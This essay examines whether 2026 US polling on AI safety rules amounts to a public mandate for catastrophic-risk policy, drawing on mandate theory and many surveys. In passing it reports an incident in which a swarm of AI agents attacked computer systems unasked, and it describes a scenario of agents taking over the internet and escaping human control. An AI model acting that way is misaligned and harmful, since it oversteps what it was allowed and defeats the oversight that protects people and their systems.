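# Whether public support for AI safety rules is a mandate for policy against catastrophic risk

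## The claim and what "mandate" means

A mandate is the authority to adopt a policy because the public has endorsed it. Some Americans who want strict safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) say that voters have given them a mandate. Survey evidence for this claim is mixed. In a survey described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the November 2026 midterm elections what had driven their vote, AI came last among the options, at one percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

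The two results do not contradict each other. A person can sincerely want tighter rules for AI companies and still vote on the cost of living. When Cygnal asked which industries the victorious Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. But the two results leave it unclear how much a legislator may claim to do in the public's name. This is even less clear when the legislator wants a rule mainly to prevent a catastrophe and many of its supporters are thinking about their jobs.

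### Who claims a mandate, and who resists

Representative Lori Trahan (2026) made this claim in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. She cited several local votes to restrict data centers, which house the computers that run AI, and exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor in their choice for Congress. (These polls may differ from Cygnal's one percent because of how the questions were asked, since a voter can call many things a major factor.) She wrote that Congress should begin by turning "the emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk into law". The consensus she meant may be among lawmakers more than voters, but she presented the resulting bill as a response to what voters asked for.

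Campaign groups had said much the same within two days of the vote. Brad Carson, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Curi (2026, *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*) that voters had sent a clear message that they want rules for AI and data centers. Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman 2026, *Statement*). Public First, a political group that supports candidates who favor AI rules, described the defeats of industry-backed Republicans as a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

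Some company leaders wanted similar policies but argued for them differently. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason depends on public opinion. Amodei also writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This implies that the public has yet to reach the verdict that Carson and Trahan assume it has already given.

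Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they shared Amodei's concerns, but President Trump called the warnings exaggerated, blamed unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). A day later he said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that hasty regulation would let China win the AI race. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, told the companies to slow down on their own if their models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. Resistance also came from Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and an OpenAI co-founder, which started in 2025 with about $100 million and supported candidates from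 both parties.

In those remarks, Trump and Johnson argued that safety rules would make the country lose its lead, not that the public opposes the rules. Someone who takes that position can accept every poll on the subject and still deny that the polls settle whether to adopt the rules. Anyone who claims a mandate therefore has to explain why the poll numbers give officials authority.

### Measures and grounds

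Much of the difficulty comes from confusing what people support with why they support it. A *measure* is the rule itself, such as mandatory testing of an AI model before its release. A *ground* is someone's reason for supporting the measure, such as fear of fraud, job losses or losing control of AI.

*Catastrophic-risk policy* means rules whose main purpose is to prevent mass death, very large damage or loss of control. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. In his September essay, Amodei describes a version of this worry in which a swarm of agents, more capable than the one in the OpenAI incident and no better behaved, takes over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought this could become possible within six to twelve months.

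Two proposals from late 2026 show what such policy looks like on paper. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments by developers
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- a slower pace at the frontier in general

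Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the summer. Her new version would also place independent evaluators inside the largest companies. Developers would have to report near misses as well as serious incidents, and the government could order them to pause a model if they failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately.

The public's grounds are more mixed than that. Trahan herself says people want to know who will be held responsible if an AI agent hurts them, whether the government will protect the country from attacks that use AI, and whether their jobs will exist in five years. One respondent in the October survey, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to exterminate humanity.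 One person can have several grounds, and a pollster who asks only for the main one will miss the rest. If Theusch supports a testing law, he and Trahan agree on the measure, but whether they agree on the grounds depends on how much weight each of them gives to job loss and to human extinction.

### Permission, authorization and instruction

People may use "mandate" to make claims of quite different strength about the same policy, such as a law that requires developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release.

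The weakest claim is *permission*, which means that the public would not object if officials passed the law. Evidence for permission is fairly easy to find, because indifference is enough. A public that never thinks about model testing permits it in this sense, provided that people would not be angry if they learned of the law and its purpose. Officials who have permission can answer the charge that they are imposing something on an unwilling country, but they cannot say that the country asked for it.

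*Authorization* is a stronger sense of "mandate". It means the public has endorsed the policy, so officials may act in its name. Indifference is no longer enough, because people must have supported the law. A legislator with authorization can answer an opponent by citing the public's decision as well as the law's merits, though colleagues are still entitled to vote no.

If a mandate is an *instruction*, officials who have one would wrong the public by failing to act, or would at least owe it an explanation. A union's members give its negotiators a mandate in this sense. Showing that officials have such a mandate requires evidence that people want the policy carried out, and want it enough to have a complaint if nothing happens.

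An instruction includes an authorization, and an authorization includes a permission, but the reverse does not hold. Political writers often move from a weaker claim to a stronger one without saying so. The claim in the title of Trahan's essay, that voters want rules, would support authorization if the rules they want are the ones she is drafting. A few paragraphs later, she writes that the American people "expect" Congress to do more than prevent a disaster, which implies an instruction. Cygnal's one percent weakens a claim of instruction far more than a claim of permission.

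### Why an election is a poor guide to policy

In everyday political talk, voters confer a mandate by electing a candidate who has promised certain policies. *Does Obama Have a "Mandate"?* (2008), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, found 204 news stories that combined the words "Obama", "election" and "mandate" within weeks of that year's vote. Most scholars of elections think claims of a mandate go far beyond what anyone can know.

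The best-known critique is Robert Dahl's, which he presented in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (Dahl 1988) and published two years later as the article "Myth of the Presidential Mandate". He reduced the popular theory to four claims: an election gives the winner legal authority; it shows which candidate the largest group of voters preferred; a clear majority preferred the winner because of his policies and want him to pursue them; and the president's policies should therefore prevail when Congress disagrees. Dahl accepts the first two claims but argues that the vote count doesn't reveal voters' reasons, which leaves the third claim, and the conclusion drawn from it, without support.

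The same election result is compatible with very different levels of support for a policy. Suppose a candidate promises cheaper housing and mandatory AI testing, and wins 60 percent of the vote. Of those 60 points, 40 come from people who want the housing but dislike the testing, and 20 from people who want both. Support for testing among all voters is then 20 percent if everyone who voted against her dislikes it, and 60 percent if they all like it.

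Dahl's examples include George H. W. Bush, who as vice-president-elect in 1980 claimed a mandate for peace and prosperity, among other things, on the basis of 50.9 percent of the vote. For the landslides of 1964 and 1972, Dahl drew on the political scientist Stanley Kelley's study of voter surveys. Large majorities of the people who cared about an issue backed some of the winners' main policies, but no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of those policies as a reason to like Lyndon Johnson, Richard Nixon or their parties. The policies were popular but played a small role in the vote, and the same is true of AI policy in 2026.

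The closest case to a real mandate in Dahl's history is the presidential election of 1832. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Bank of the United States that year, and the bank became the main issue in the election. When Jackson won, even some opponents privately regarded the result as something like a popular ratification. An election can therefore come close to a vote on a policy if that policy dominates it. AI did not dominate the 2026 midterms, and Dahl says that elections do not give congressional majorities a popular mandate either.

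Kelley was less pessimistic because he thought sample surveys had made it possible again to discover why people voted as they did. On his approach, the election puts someone in office, and surveys supply the information about policy. Dahl granted that this might make a well-grounded claim to a mandate possible. But he added that it would take a complex analysis, that politicians always claim their mandates before anyone has done the analysis, and that the results may give those claims little support.

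Under mandate theory as Kelley describes it, governments also should not undertake major innovations, except in emergencies, until the electorate has had a chance to consider them in an election. If that is right, officials need a mandate before they adopt such a policy. Dahl's own position is much less restrictive. He holds that winning an election gives presidents and members of Congress the authority, right and opportunity to seek the policies they favor by constitutional means. They may argue that a majority supports those policies, but they may not treat the election as having settled the matter.

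### Mandates as a shared reading of an election

Grossback, Peterson and Stimson later asked what politicians believe voters meant, rather than what voters did mean. In *Comparing Competing Theories on the Causes of Mandate Perceptions* (2005), they accept that the standard answer to "do mandates exist?" is no. But they argue that members of Congress sometimes conclude that voters have sent them a message, and change how they vote because of it. They call this a new form of mandate, whatever the voters intended. Their book *Mandate Politics* (2006) develops the theory more fully.

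They measured the effect through roll-call votes. For each congressional session since 1960, they classed votes as liberal or conservative and calculated each member's usual balance between the two. They then counted the members who, early in the session, moved more than one standard deviation from their usual balance toward the side that had won the election. They used these counts to compare two explanations. The first, taken from the political scientist Patricia Conley, is that Congress yields because a popular president claims a mandate. The second is that members see the election results as news that public opinion has moved, and fear for their own seats. The second explanation fitted the votes better. It also explains why a landslide may carry no mandate in this sense. Everyone expected Nixon to win easily in 1972, so members of Congress learned little from the result.

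In earlier work, Grossback, Peterson and Stimson counted the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994 as mandates. Their *Electoral Mandates in American Politics* (2007) describes the effect of a mandate as a burst of unusual activity in Congress that lasts some months, though the resulting laws can last for decades.

The 2026 midterms may be such an election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after that the vote would decide what happens to AI, even though AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local contests. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months. The Democrats had also done better than almost anyone predicted, and surprise makes members of Congress revise their beliefs about the public.

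Hashim's forecast could be correct without giving anyone authority. Legislators act on a shared reading of an election even if it is mistaken, so anyone who claims a mandate to justify a policy still has to show that the reading is accurate. The method also deals with broad movements to the left or right, so it cannot show that voters endorsed a particular rule on AI testing, especially when concern about AI crosses party lines, as it did in the October survey.

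### The argument for a mandate

A pollster can ask about a single measure, which avoids the bundling that troubled Dahl, but the answers aren't binding and respondents give up nothing by answering. An election's result binds everyone, but voters are seldom choosing a specific policy. A ballot measure can put a single policy to a binding vote. Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in November, but a vote on whether to build a data center in one's county doesn't show how voters want AI models to be tested. The local votes are also a limited guide to opinion about data centers. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who works with Democratic candidates, was wary of reading a national mandate into them because parts of the country want the investment.

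Defenders of a mandate for AI safety therefore have to combine the two sources, much as Kelley proposed. The election supplies officials with the power to legislate, and the polls supply the public's view of what they should do with it. Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Large majorities support testing of AI systems, liability for AI companies and slower development.
2. This support survives changes in wording, mention of the costs and exposure to opposing arguments.
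3. The support counts although voters rank AI low among the issues that matter to them.
4. Supporters of a measure need not share the policymaker's ground for it.
5. The rule that officials write is the rule that the public endorsed.
6. Officials have been open enough about their purpose for the support to count.

Therefore, officials have a mandate for catastrophic-risk policy.

The argument concludes that the public has authorized policy against catastrophic risk. The weaker claim that the public permits such policy would not need many of the premises, since it requires only that people don't object. The stronger claim that the public has instructed officials to act would need a stronger third premise, that people care enough about AI rules for inaction to wrong them. Every version stronger than permission also assumes that public endorsement gives officials some authority. A follower of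 Edmund Burke, who thought that representatives owe voters their own judgment, would dispute that assumption.

Polls can settle how large the majorities are and, in good part, how stable they are. They can't settle whether a weakly held preference should count, or whether agreement on a measure is enough when people's reasons differ, because those are questions of political morality. Judging whether the final rule matches the measure the public supported partly requires reading legal texts, because a survey question about "testing" doesn't include the thresholds, list of dangers and penalties that a statute needs.

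The premises about grounds and openness depend on each other, because the freer supporters are to have their own reasons, the more it matters whether officials have been candid about theirs. Suppose a man supports a testing law because he fears fraud, while the legislator drafting it is worried about engineered pandemics. If she has said so in public, he has little to complain about, because he knew, or could have known, what the law was for, and he gets tests he wanted. If she kept quiet because she expected to lose his support, she seems to have taken it rather than been given it.

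## What majorities support, and on what grounds

The argument's first premise combines three measures: testing AI systems, holding AI companies liable and slowing development. Pollsters have asked a lot about testing and much less about liability. When they ask about pace, they mostly ask for opinions on how fast AI is moving, and a person can think it is moving too fast without wanting a law to slow it down.

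### Testing and safety standards

Majorities are largest on questions about testing and standards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, asked US adults whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. Eighty-six percent supported this and 9 percent opposed it.

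In June the survey company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about more specific requirements. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent supported making companies publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review of those systems before deployment. Eighty percent would give the federal government the power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. These requirements are fairly close to what Amodei and Trahan propose.

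The 89 percent probably includes people without a settled view. Verasight's answer options ran from strong support to strong opposition, and the reported shares add up to 100 percent with nobody undecided. Many respondents said they were unsure when a question allowed it. Thirty-five percent didn't know whether the government or the companies should have the final say in a dispute about safety. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. A little over half of the sample strongly supported each of the two testing requirements, which is probably closer to the share who had thought about the issue.

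Questions about regulation in general produce smaller majorities. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults, conducted in June and July, on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent said too little, including 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans, and 8 percent said too much. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October report from a progressive polling project, 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Likely voters in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. The Annenberg and Navigator questions measure opinion relative to current policy.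 Someone who thinks the government has done about enough can still favor testing before release, so figures in the sixties and the eighties are compatible.

More people support testing than support putting the government in charge of it. In a Gallup survey, 97 percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 72 percent wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. But only 54 percent said the US government should write the rules for private companies, about the same as the share who thought companies should work out a common set. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent included independent experts outside government and the industry, and 33 percent included a new federal agency. A law that relies on outside evaluators fits these answers better than one that gives the whole job to officials.

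"Testing" can also mean different things. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults on several proposals and then asked for their views. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports that 79 percent favored making certain AI programs pass a government test before anyone could use them. The test would apply to programs that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, banking and criminal justice, and would look for legal violations, bias and security weaknesses. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be a different measure, though a newspaper might report both as "AI testing".

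### Slower development

In the AP-NORC survey that found eight in ten adults wanting AI under human control, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults in late September from a probability panel, whose members are recruited at random. The parties differ more on pace than on human control, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

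A Quinnipiac University poll offered respondents four options for what US AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down, for a total of 77 percent. A poll published twelve days earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

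These answers don't amount to support for a legal limit on the pace of AI development. AP-NORC asked respondents to judge the pace, and Quinnipiac asked what companies should do without specifying whether the government should require it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) places regulation on a scale that runs from slowing development by non-mandatory means to banning it. Someone who tells a pollster "slow down" could have any point on that scale in mind. Even David Sacks, who wanted any slowdown to be the companies' own choice, could consistently have picked the option that 47 percent chose in the Quinnipiac poll.

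The 86 percent who back independent standards even if development slows as a result come closer to endorsing a slowdown by law, but they endorse the standards and say only that they would accept the delay. The premise is therefore well supported for testing and only partly supported for pace. Large majorities want AI companies to slow down, but the polls don't establish how many want Congress to set the pace.

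### Liability

The best recent figures on liability come from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans through a national sample and larger samples in six mostly Republican states. About 80 percent wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harms to children. Toscano and Stone also cite an earlier survey in which respondents agreed by nine to one that families should be able to sue an AI company whose product harmed a child.

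The new survey also described five incidents and asked whether the company responsible should face major financial fines or penalties. Seventy percent said yes if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to die by suicide, and the same share did if it gave instructions to a terrorist. Support was 69 percent if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 58 percent if it made a major error in a legal case, and 43 percent if it gave wrong help with a student's homework.

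These voters seem to care about how serious the harm is, and very little about whether it is a family tragedy, an attack or a machine out of control. That helps the case for holding companies responsible for catastrophes. But a fine paid to the state differs from liability in the usual legal sense, which lets victims recover damages, and the 80 percent figure concerns only children. The institute also has a position in this debate, though it says it worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. Because there are so few other surveys on the subject, the safest conclusion is that large majorities support making companies pay for grave harms, but nobody has measured support for a general liability rule nearly as well.

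### Safety against innovation in seven countries

A yes-or-no question lets people favor safety without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, they have to choose between packages, and the researcher works out which parts drove their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report such an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They ran it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

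Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Every proposal had three features:

- its purpose, either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- its authors, either government authorities or technology firms
- its level, either national or international

A computer set the proposals' features at random. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Because of this randomization, Lundgren and Tallberg could compare how often people chose proposals with each of the two purposes and attribute the difference to the purpose itself.

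Proposals aimed at safety did better by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. Since people pick exactly one proposal from each pair, the average proposal wins half the time, so a 12-point gap means that safety proposals won about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. The preference is actually somewhat stronger than that. In about 43 percent of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, and purpose could not affect the choice. If *p* is the rate at which the safety proposal won in the remaining pairs, then

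0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *p* = 56%,

which gives a *p* of about 61 percent. That is a clear majority, but a long way from Quinnipiac's 86. Some of the difference comes from the method, because the other two features also pull people's choices about and the main analysis includes inattentive respondents. Some of it probably reflects the fact that innovation is worth something to people when they have to give it up.

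The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.072, meaning that if they had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time). Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

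The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and the preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. It did not cover catastrophic risks, though warfare came closest because the concerns there include the erosion of human control. A preference this consistent might well extend to engineered pandemics or runaway AI systems, but respondents never had to weigh those risks against innovation.

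### What people are afraid of

In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). Most Americans in the CBS News poll also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Worries once held mainly by campaigners against extreme risk are now common.

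The public has many concerns about AI besides losing control of it. In the AP-NORC survey, about as many people wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March release with the same title as the September poll, reported that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the summer about AI's effects over the next ten years, 69 percent expected harm to privacy and data security, 61 percent to children's safety online and 58 percent to employment. Across its two 2026 surveys, the center asked about thirteen areas, including medical research and utility bills but not loss of control.

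Poll categories can also combine catastrophic risks with other harms. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns, 44 percent chose safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35 percent each. But the safety category included scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so people worried about scams and people worried about human extinction could both have chosen it.

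Quinnipiac tried to separate two of the dangers. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this to mean that Americans were much more worried about misuse by people. The result is evidence against the claim that the public's main fear is loss of control. It is weaker evidence against public support for catastrophic-risk policy as a whole, which also covers mass death caused by people who use AI as a weapon. Both options mentioned harm to humanity, but some of the 52 percent may have been thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus and others of fraud.

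Respondents said only which danger was worse. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival and 33 percent put autonomous agents first, at least 40 percent of adults had some concern about survival without ranking autonomous agents above human misuse. These people may still worry about loss of control, but less than they worry about misuse.

### How far support and worry overlap

If 86 percent of respondents support a measure and 73 percent have a particular worry, those totals limit how many could do both but don't give the exact share. That figure would be in the cross-tabulation, which pollsters often leave out of their summaries.

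Suppose that a share *a* of the public holds one view and a share *b* holds another. Adding *a* and *b* counts the people who hold both views twice. Subtract them once, and the result is the share who hold at least one of the views, which can't be more than 100 percent. It follows that

share holding both ≥ *a* + *b* − 100%.

The overlap also can't be larger than the smaller of the two shares.

In Quinnipiac's figures, 86 percent of adults back independent standards and 73 percent have some concern about human survival. At least 59 percent (86 + 73 − 100) must therefore hold both views, and at most 73 percent can, so between 13 and 27 percent back the standards without that concern. The true overlap is probably above the minimum. If the two views were unrelated, about 63 percent of adults (86 percent of the 73 percent) would hold both. In other surveys, people who see AI as dangerous are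 more likely to want regulation, so the overlap should be higher still. Sampling error could shift all these numbers by a few points.

The method works only when both figures come from the same respondents, and it establishes little when the two shares are near one half. At the end of September, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. These totals guarantee only that 19 percent held both views. In principle, two-thirds of the opponents could expect humans to stay in charge, so the totals don't show that people oppose superintelligence because they expect to lose control of it.

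| Survey | First view | Second view | Hold both | Hold only the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Back independent standards (86%) | Very or somewhat concerned about survival (73%) | 59–73% | 13–27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Back independent standards (86%) | Very concerned about survival (38%) | 24–38% | 48–62% |
| Labow | Protecting workers highly important (about 80%) | Human control highly important (about 80%) | about 60–80% | about 0–20% |
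| Mousicos | Oppose building superintelligence (58%) | Expect little or no human control (61%) | 19–58% | 0–39% |

In the two Quinnipiac rows, more than two-thirds of the people who back standards have at least some concern about survival, but fewer than half are very concerned. Both rows are correct, though campaigners will prefer the first and their opponents the second.

Given the shares in the AP-NORC row, at least about six in ten adults must have rated both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. This overlap counts against the common description of the public as a large group that fears for its jobs and a small one that fears for humanity. Respondents could easily rate many things highly, but they didn't rate everything that way. According to Fortune, only about half gave technological innovation the same importance, and slightly fewer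 gave it to competition with China.

### Whether the worry is the reason

Even a complete overlap would not establish why people support the rules. A mother may worry that AI could end humanity, think nobody can do anything about it, and back safety standards because a chatbot gave her son dangerous advice. She would count among the 59 percent, but fear of extinction is not her reason, because she would back the standards just as firmly without it. To find out people's reasons, pollsters would have to ask supporters why they want the rule, or randomly vary the rule's stated purpose and see whether support changes. They have rarely done either.

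A German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over, conducted in June 2023, is one of the few that let people explain their views. Interviewers asked those who saw AI as a risk to say why. The survey team coded the answers, which Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, grouped into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and general uncertainty about society. But the interviewers did not ask why there should be laws about AI. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, and on their politics. The survey is also more than three years old, from a time when few people had used an AI agent or read about one attacking computer systems.

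Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who saw AI as a high risk to society, and no significant difference by occupation or by trust in technology firms. The last result is surprising, since distrust of the companies seems an obvious reason to support regulation. Seventy-four percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 43 percent of Verasight's thought the industry's own proposals for regulation were designed mainly to benefit the companies. Distrust may be so common, at least in the United States, that it doesn't distinguish supporters from everyone else. Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI was an opportunity or a risk "to human society", so people could have had unemployment or extinction in mind.

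Many people who don't fear AI also want it regulated. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 83 percent of the people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 57 percent of those who expected good and bad in equal measure and 43 percent of those who expected a very positive effect. The most pessimistic group was 22 percent of the sample, so it accounted for only about 18 points of the overall 65 percent who wanted the government to do more. In October, 57 percent of the people who told Navigator Research that they love AI also wanted more regulation of it. Enthusiasts can want rules because they want AI to be safe.

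The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came a little closer to people's reasons by asking which arguments they found convincing. Between 77 and 84 percent were convinced by the arguments for regulating AI that makes decisions about people, including the argument that it is better to prevent harm than to react once significant harm has occurred. People can accept that argument whatever harm they have in mind. The survey also tested a more specific reason, about weapons. Seventy-four percent favored a treaty to ban weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control, and between 74 and 81 percent found the arguments for it convincing, including the argument that the risk of such weapons getting out of control is too high. Most people also found the arguments against the treaty convincing, so these answers are weak evidence of which arguments decided people's views.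 Still, they show that a large part of the public will accept loss of control as a reason for a rule when someone presents it as one.

Safety standards for the most powerful AI models, the rule closest to catastrophic-risk policy, have broad support, but voters support some related rules more strongly. In *Proceed with Caution*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, 84 percent of voters supported these standards, and 83 percent supported standards for chatbots that children use. But only 58 percent strongly supported the standards for the most powerful models, compared with 70 percent for children's chatbots and 74 percent for protecting victims of scams and deepfakes.

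On this evidence, most supporters of AI safety standards have at least some concern about human survival alongside their concerns about work, children and fraud, as the truck driver Ron Theusch does. Most of them share a legislator's fear of catastrophe to some degree, but give it less weight than she does. The usual picture, in which the public wants AI rules for everyday reasons and officials want them to prevent disaster, is therefore about half right. It describes the 13 to 27 percent of adults who back safety standards with no worry about human survival, and it matches the order in which many people rank their fears.

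## Whether the support survives wording, cost and opposing argument

Wording affects poll answers, so the large majorities for AI rules could partly reflect how pollsters asked. The argument's second premise, however, is that support remains when the wording changes, when people hear about the costs and when they hear opponents' arguments.

One reason to doubt the support is that people answer survey questions they have never considered. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 65 percent took the same side in successive interviews, when 50 percent would have done so by tossing a coin. If everyone either had a settled opinion or guessed, then 30 percent had a settled opinion and 70 percent guessed, because half of the guessers would have matched by chance (30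 + 35 = 65). Converse later called such guesses non-attitudes.

Guessing alone can't create a lopsided majority, because it pulls a result toward 50–50. Suppose a poll finds 80 percent support and 30 percent of respondents guessed. Half the guesses, or 15 points, went to support, so the other 65 points came from the 70 percent who had an opinion. The 80 percent figure then overstates the share of respondents who hold the view (65 percent) but understates support among those with an opinion (93 percent). Guessing distorts the result more when something pushes all the guesses the same way.

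The tendency to agree can make people with no opinion on a policy appear to support it. Some people say yes to almost any statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Researchers measure the effect by giving a statement to one group and its opposite to a similar group. The psychologist Jon Krosnick, who reviewed such experiments in 1999, put the average effect at about ten points. A question that mentions a policy's benefits but not its costs also raises support, even among people who do have opinions, because they may never have weighed the two.

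Many survey answers about AI probably reflect weakly held opinions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Nearly all of them, 25 percent of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two issues. Some may feel that nothing can be done, but others probably gave the question only a few seconds' thought.

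### Eight questions about oversight

The best material for testing the premise comes from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates measures against AI catastrophes. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The respondents came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points is valid only if weighting makes them resemble other voters. The use of volunteers probably does not explain the majority, though, because most people in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's nationally representative sample also wanted the government to do more.

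Eight of the institute's questions concern federal oversight of advanced AI. Five ask respondents to choose between two approaches, and three ask whether they support a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Against | Objection in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| Bill requiring companies to test models before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
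| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | Staying ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Formal review before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
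| Testing by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Government influence, slower development |

Supporters of oversight outnumber opponents by at least five to two on every question, but the level of support varies by 19 points. The questions differ in the policies they describe as well as in their wording. Two of them mention nearly the same objections, yet 71 percent supported a bill that makes companies run tests, while 59 percent supported having government experts test models. In a Gallup survey, more people wanted the government to conduct safety tests (48 percent) than wanted companies to (37 percent), which is evidence against distrust of government as the explanation for the 12-point difference. We can't tell from these two questions how much of the difference is due to the wording and how much to the policy.

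The 78 percent comes from the question whose wording most favors regulation. Its no-regulation option puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the other option describes standards that would stop AI from helping to create biological weapons or evading human control. The question mentions no drawbacks of regulation, although the AI Policy Institute writes in its report on the survey that its central questions presented regulation with the counterargument attached. Several of the other questions do include a counterargument. In the three questions on single proposals, which present objections, support is between 59 and 71 percent. A figure in that range is a fairer estimate of support among people who have just heard a short case against the rules.

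### The ban that wins and loses

The institute also asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows that such systems would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent.

The answers are consistent. Most voters prefer standards to a ban, a ban to no regulation and, when asked directly, standards to no regulation. At least 42 percent of voters (63 − 21) treat the ban as a second choice, picking it over no regulation but not over standards. Similarly, support for banning local data centers fell from 57 to 38 percent when the institute changed the alternative from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them.

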